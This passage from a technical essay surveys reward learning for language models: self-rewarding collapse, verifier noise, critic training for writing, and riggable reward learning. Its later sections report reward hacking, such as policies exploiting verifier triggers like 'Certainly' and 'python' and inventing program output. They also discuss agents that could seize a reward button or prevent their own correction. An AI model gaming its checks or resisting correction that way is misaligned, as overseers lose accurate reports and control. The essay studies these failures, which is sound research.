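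The turning point depends heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A model related to Qwen2.5-1.5B, but first trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. He et al. suggest using the timing of the turning point to choose models for ordinary training with a verifier. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps for the share of correct rewards to fall below 1%, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from later training with true rewards. The test needs no answer key and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven with a verifier.

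*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reproduced the collapse in a simpler neural network. The vote's reward approached 1 while accuracy fell to chance, because the network gave the same answer to every input. Strengthening a component shared by all inputs made the collapse more frequent, until nearly every run failed.

### What delays or prevents the collapse

In the simpler network, a bonus for varied answers prevented the collapse, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network spread its answers evenly, but according to patterns in its features that had nothing to do with the task.

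*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested such bonuses on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. In some settings, a bonus strong enough to prevent varied answers from collapsing was too weak to restore variety after a collapse. Adding the bonus at the start is therefore safer than waiting until the answers collapse.

Training is more stable on fewer problems. He et al. gave every run 600 updates and varied only the number of problems. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They think training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without shifting its general behaviour. Training on the 40 problems of an AMC test was also stable, which supports Zuo et al.'s use of the method on small tests.

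He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the initial vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. They present this as evidence that small sets are safe. The result also casts doubt on the idea that correct votes explain the gains from small sets, since wrong labels produced gains here, as they had for Shao and colleagues.

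A program can also monitor training for warning signs. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks two numbers for each problem that can be computed without knowing the correct answer: the share of answers that match the winning answer, and how often the winning answer has changed recently. But a model may show full agreement and no changes whether it has learned the solution or settled on a mistake, so this monitoring works best before the vote has settled.

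Outside information addresses the cause more directly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before the vote, so that a wrong answer doesn't win just because it is common. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator gave favourable answers to questions about its solutions. Late in training, the model learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions, and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward rose. Showing the evaluator the true answer for just 1% of the prompts prevented this. This is surprising, because a trick that fooled the evaluator on the other 99% would still have raised the average reward.

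He and colleagues also let the model check its own work on Countdown, where testing an expression is much easier than finding one. The share of correct verdicts dropped at around step 200, when the policy began to exploit the checker, then recovered and stayed above one half, while the real success rate kept rising. An instruction-trained model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%, but a base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

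He and colleagues count this as an external reward, but the verdicts still come from the model, so they do not ground the reward as running the arithmetic would. The experiment shows that self-reward can last longer on a task where the model is much better at judging solutions than at producing them.

### A separate judge for writing

Creative writing has no easy check, so Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) used a separate language model as a critic in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. The critic writes advice on a draft rather than predicting a return, and the policy, which they call the actor, uses the advice to revise the draft. The critic and actor both began as copies of Qwen3-8B.

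The critic writes four pieces of advice on the same draft, and the actor revises the draft separately using each one. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, receives the request, draft, advice and revision together. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the advice identified a real weakness, whether the actor followed it and whether that aspect improved. The critic trains on these scores with GRPO. The actor then trains with DPO on 2,000 pairs in which a revision beat its draft. After three rounds of both steps, the actor should write better first drafts.

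The critic's reward depends on the actor because good advice doesn't help if the actor can't carry it out. In a preliminary test, the judge rated larger critics' advice more highly, but the same actor's revisions hardly improved.

| How the actor trained | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 72.33 |
| Advice from gpt-oss-120B itself | 75.41 |
| Critic rewarded for good-looking advice | 75.18 |
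| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 |
| Critic rewarded for advice the actor used successfully | 75.96 |
| The same, with critic and actor training in turn | 76.72 |

The small critic thus did slightly better than the large model that judged it. This is possible because the judge sees the revision, whereas a critic must give its advice before the revision is written. Advice also had to fit the draft to be useful. Before any actor training, revisions based on the critic's advice gained 2.78 points, compared with 0.97 for revisions without advice and 0.55 for those based on advice about a different text.

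The judge's weights never change, so the critic and the actor can't shift its standards as a self-rewarding model can shift its own. But the judge is still a learned predictor of quality, and the Atari experiments with frozen reward models showed that a policy can learn to exploit a frozen predictor. Kim and colleagues had another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8, score 800 of the revisions. It chose the same best revision as the first judge for 89.5% of prompts and agreed with it on 77.9% of the pairs that neither had scored as a tie. This agreement makes it less likely that the scores reflect one judge's quirks, but two language models may share a bias, such as a preference for polished prose.

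Better evidence comes from three students who compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the actor trained with the static critic to the original model in 42 cases and the original in 3. They preferred the alternating version to the static one in 36 cases and the static one in 5, a much clearer difference than the 0.76 points on WritingBench. Training did not use the students' preferences, so they are a check on the judge. But the students read the results of only three rounds, and the failures under self-assigned reward often appeared only after a long period of improvement.

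## Errors that the grounding signal does not correct

A reward predictor can stay wrong even when it has a grounding signal, an outside source of correction that self-rewarding models lacked. The learner may never take the action that would expose the predictor's mistake, the signal may contain mistakes, or the learner may be able to influence the signal.

### Options the learner stops trying

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner knows this. The second always gives 0.6, but the learner estimates it at 0.3. If the learner always takes the option with the higher estimate, it never tries the second one, so the estimate stays at 0.3 and the learner misses out on 0.1 of reward with every choice.

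An estimate of 0.9 would be just as far from the true value, but the learner would act on it. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate would fall to about 0.7 after ten tries and keep approaching 0.6. Even if the second option were worse than the safe one, with an average reward of only 0.4, the learner would give it up after 16 tries, for a total loss of 1.6. The loss from an overestimate is therefore limited, unlike the loss from an underestimate.

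The learner can acquire a lasting underestimate even if it starts with the correct value. Suppose the second option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the step size is 0.3. Two failures in a row multiply the estimate by 0.49, which puts it below 0.5 whatever it was before. Such a run is bound to happen eventually, and on average the learner abandons the better option within nine tries. The safe option never has a run of failures, so the learner looks cautious even though nothing in its learning rule penalises risk.

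This is the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) used it to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. Repeating what has worked can be enough to produce this behaviour, which is usually attributed to personality or culture.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that sample an apparently inferior option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Suppose two people have each tried a restaurant five times. One overrates it by 0.2 and goes 20 more times, and the other underrates it by 0.2 and goes twice more. If the later visits are typical and each person averages all their visits, the first now overrates it by 0.04 and the second underrates it by 0.14. Their errors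 cancelled at the start, but now their average opinion is too low.

Avoidance can preserve a fear in the same way. Someone who crosses the street whenever a dog approaches never finds out how many dogs are friendly. According to Byrnes, Burns lost his fear of heights only because he stayed on the ladder.

Programmers can prevent many self-sealing underestimates by starting every estimate too high. If both options start at 1, the learner tries each until experience lowers its estimate. But once experience has lowered the estimates, a run of bad luck can still make the learner abandon a good option, and it won't detect if an abandoned option later improves. In a neural network, training on familiar states may also lower the estimates for states the learner has never visited.

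Occasional random choices give lasting protection. If the learner in the first example chooses at random 10% of the time, it tries the underrated option on 5% of its choices. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate needs 11 tries to rise from 0.3 to above 0.5, or about 220 choices.

When a program learns only from fixed recordings, overestimates become more harmful than underestimates. Its policy picks the action with the highest estimate, and that action tends to be overrated, like the answers that a fixed reward model scores highest. The error remains because the program can't try the action and lower the estimate. Q-learning also passes the error back to earlier states, because its target uses the highest estimate for the next state. Engineers therefore often reverse the advice about starting values. They lower the estimates of actions that the recordings rarely contain, or keep the policy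 close to the recorded behaviour.

### Verifiers that make random mistakes

Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and the verifier reverses its verdict 20% of the time. A correct answer then earns a reward with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, so the expected reward is

$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6\,p$$

A better policy still earns more on average. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.56, whereas a perfect verifier would raise it to 0.60. Because the difference is smaller, the program needs nearly three times as many attempts to detect it equally reliably.

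If the verifier accepts a share $f_+$ of wrong answers (false positives) and rejects a share $f_-$ of correct ones (false negatives), the expected reward is

$$f_+ + J\,p, \qquad J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with such a verifier. In their model, the policy learns when $J$ is positive, drifts when $J$ is zero and learns to give wrong answers when $J$ is negative. As long as $J$ is positive, the model predicts that noise changes the speed of learning but not the end point. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the predicted reversal at $J = 0$, but the final score also varied with noise. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that this score was 20.8 with a clean verifier. At $J = 0.3$, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were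 false positives.

Real verifiers can be quite inaccurate. The survey describes an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. In another study it covers, a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its $J$ was about 0.5.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise training can tolerate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on basic Python problems and scored it on 90 other problems using error-free test results. The average score was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one percentage point of that at noise rates of up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. Because there were so few problems and runs, the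 95% interval for the difference at 20% noise is wide, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

That noise was mild because each reversal applied to all the answers in a GRPO group at once. Each reversal negated every advantage in the group, so at a 20% rate the average advantage was still 0.6 times the correct one. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual answers instead, a rate of only 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

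Groups in which every answer is wrong probably account for part of the difference. Reversing such a group does no harm, because GRPO learns nothing when all the answers earn the same reward. But if the verifier mistakenly accepts one of eight wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and the policy learns to repeat it.

If the error rates are known, the program can correct the reward. In the 20% example, subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6 gives a reward of 1.33 for an accepted answer and −0.33 for a rejected one, and the average is again $p$. GRPO's normalisation removes any constant shift or scaling, so the correction has to be applied after normalisation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested two such corrections, and both improved training. One needs only the false negative rate, which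 they estimated during training by having a small model recheck some of the rejected answers.

### Mistakes the policy can learn to trigger

Many verifiers accept some kinds of wrong answer more often than others, although it is convenient to assume a constant error rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added both constant-rate and selective errors to a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps and then measured the true share of correct answers.

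| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
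| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did far less damage than accepting every answer that contained the word "Certainly", because a policy can learn to write a word but not to trigger a random error. As it learns to do so, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards 0, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that learning stops. With the verifier that accepted approximate answers, this took only about 50 steps.

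The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. Models that learned to say "Certainly" went on to do the sum, mostly correctly. Those that learned to say "python" wrote something resembling a program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by taking all the answers that contain a trigger and averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them. They then trained separate copies of OLMo3-7B with various three-word triggers:

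| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Average true advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Triggers that accompany wrong answers are dangerous if they are common at the start of training. If they are rare, training can eliminate them before the policy learns to exploit them. An instruction-trained model never wrote "python" during training, so the error tied to that word did it no harm.

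The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In one test, the researchers halved the range of approximate answers the verifier accepted, so that it covered only values on one side of the correct answer. This reduced the verifier's mistakes but made training go worse, especially for OLMo, possibly because the policy learned to err in one direction.

False negatives were much less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo fooled the language detector by inserting repeated English words.

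These errors were planted in a simple task, but *Checking the Checkers* reports similar failures with real judges. One policy trained against a language model judge ended up producing "Thought Process:" as 94% of its outputs, because the judge tended to approve such openings. Not every real loophole leads to this kind of failure. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines naturally occurring false positives in a set of programming tests. In training on leaky tests that the survey covers, the leaks raised the reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.20.

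Occasional access to a correct verifier helps, but how often the policy needs it depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step mostly eliminated the plateaus, while preventing the collapse caused by "python" required one at every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Choosing which reward to learn

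A learner can also affect the signal itself. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, studied an agent that learns what its reward function is while trying to maximise it. Let $h$ be everything that the agent does and observes in an episode, and let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process then gives to reward function $R$. The agent picks the policy with the highest average value of

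$$\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h)$$

Its actions therefore affect both how well it does and the standard by which it measures that.

In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to become. A child who has learned the banker's reward function gets a reward of 10 for being a banker, and a child who has learned the doctor's reward function gets 1 for being a doctor. Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then asks the mother because that leads to the larger reward, even though her answer provides no new information.

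The child would do this even at a price. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1 under either reward function:

| | Under the banker's reward function | Under the doctor's |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the child judges each choice by the reward function that choice leads to, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

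Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn. It is unriggable if the average

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point in the episode on. They proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss under every reward function it might learn, as the child did. With a riggable process, there is always some way of relabelling the reward functions that would make it do so.

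Unriggable learning can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

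A stricter condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, and the agent's experience serves only as evidence about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

The child's learning would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed and the child didn't know which career they favoured, because asking either parent would reveal the same fact.

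In a small simulated world, agents with riggable learning also avoided learning. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and stayed undecided, because half of the banker's reward exceeded the full doctor's reward. It expected a reward of 4.9 but earned −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

The researchers propose defining the reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed policy, such as always asking the mother, so that the agent can't change the answer by choosing whom to ask. They concede that a process that lets people change the reward while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with the advice from the Atari experiments to keep collecting human feedback during training. The conflict is milder for the policies in those experiments, because they learned from the reward model's current scores and didn't plan around future labels.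 They could still have earned more reward through behaviour that misled a rater.

### Grounded rewards and intended goals

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that future agents should learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards that come from measurable quantities such as health metrics, profits or exam results. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward. The user's feedback would adjust the combination over time, so a little human data could guide a great deal of learning.

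Byrnes objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that such a reward can be perfectly grounded and still not measure what the user wants. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination rewards something harmful. If the user's feedback counts too, a capable agent can get more reward by pressuring the user into giving good feedback, which makes the process riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' terms.

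Byrnes's other objection is that the reward may correct the critic too late. An agent of this kind uses its critic to choose between plans, and the reward corrects the critic only after the agent has carried out a plan. By then the agent may have copied itself elsewhere or changed its own reward function. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. Their learned values underestimate the drug's innate reward, so they never have the experience that would correct the underestimate. Some recovering addicts even take medication that blocks the reward. These people welcome the uncorrected underestimate, but it would worry a programmer who relies on the reward to control an agent.

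Silver argued in a podcast that if an agent began to cause distress, human feedback would lead it to change what it was optimising, though he acknowledged that much research remains. This works for mistakes that people notice while they can still correct them, but it doesn't address Byrnes's concern about agents that anticipate the correction and prevent it.

In the best reply to Byrnes, a commenter on his essay argues that developers will have to solve much of this problem just to make agents useful. An agent that earns reward with papers that only look right, or with code that doesn't work, isn't very capable. AlphaZero became superhuman in games, where the rules left almost no room for such tricks. If loopholes limit what agents can do elsewhere, developers will have to close them before agents become dangerous.

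Byrnes answers that a simple reward button would be enough for many purposes. The owner would press it only after confirming that the work had succeeded, for instance once the money was in the bank. The agent would need to learn from rare rewards, but he expects any very capable agent to manage that. The button would make the agent useful without making it share the owner's goals, and would stop working once the agent could seize the button.

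Egashira and colleagues' results give the commenter some support. The policy that learned to write "python" became useless, and any developer would have noticed. But the policies that learned to say "Certainly" still solved more than half their problems, so a loophole can persist in a fairly competent system. Byrnes is worried about policies that can resist correction, and none of these could.

The commenter objected that waiting for people to grade the work would lose most of the benefit of automation and limit the agent to work that human experts can judge. Byrnes replied that people can often judge a result without knowing how to produce it. For example, anyone who uses an umbrella can tell whether it keeps off the rain. He made an exception for AI safety research, where long-running disagreements between experts show that wrong arguments can be convincing. An agent rewarded for such research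 would learn to produce whatever persuaded the person with the reward button.
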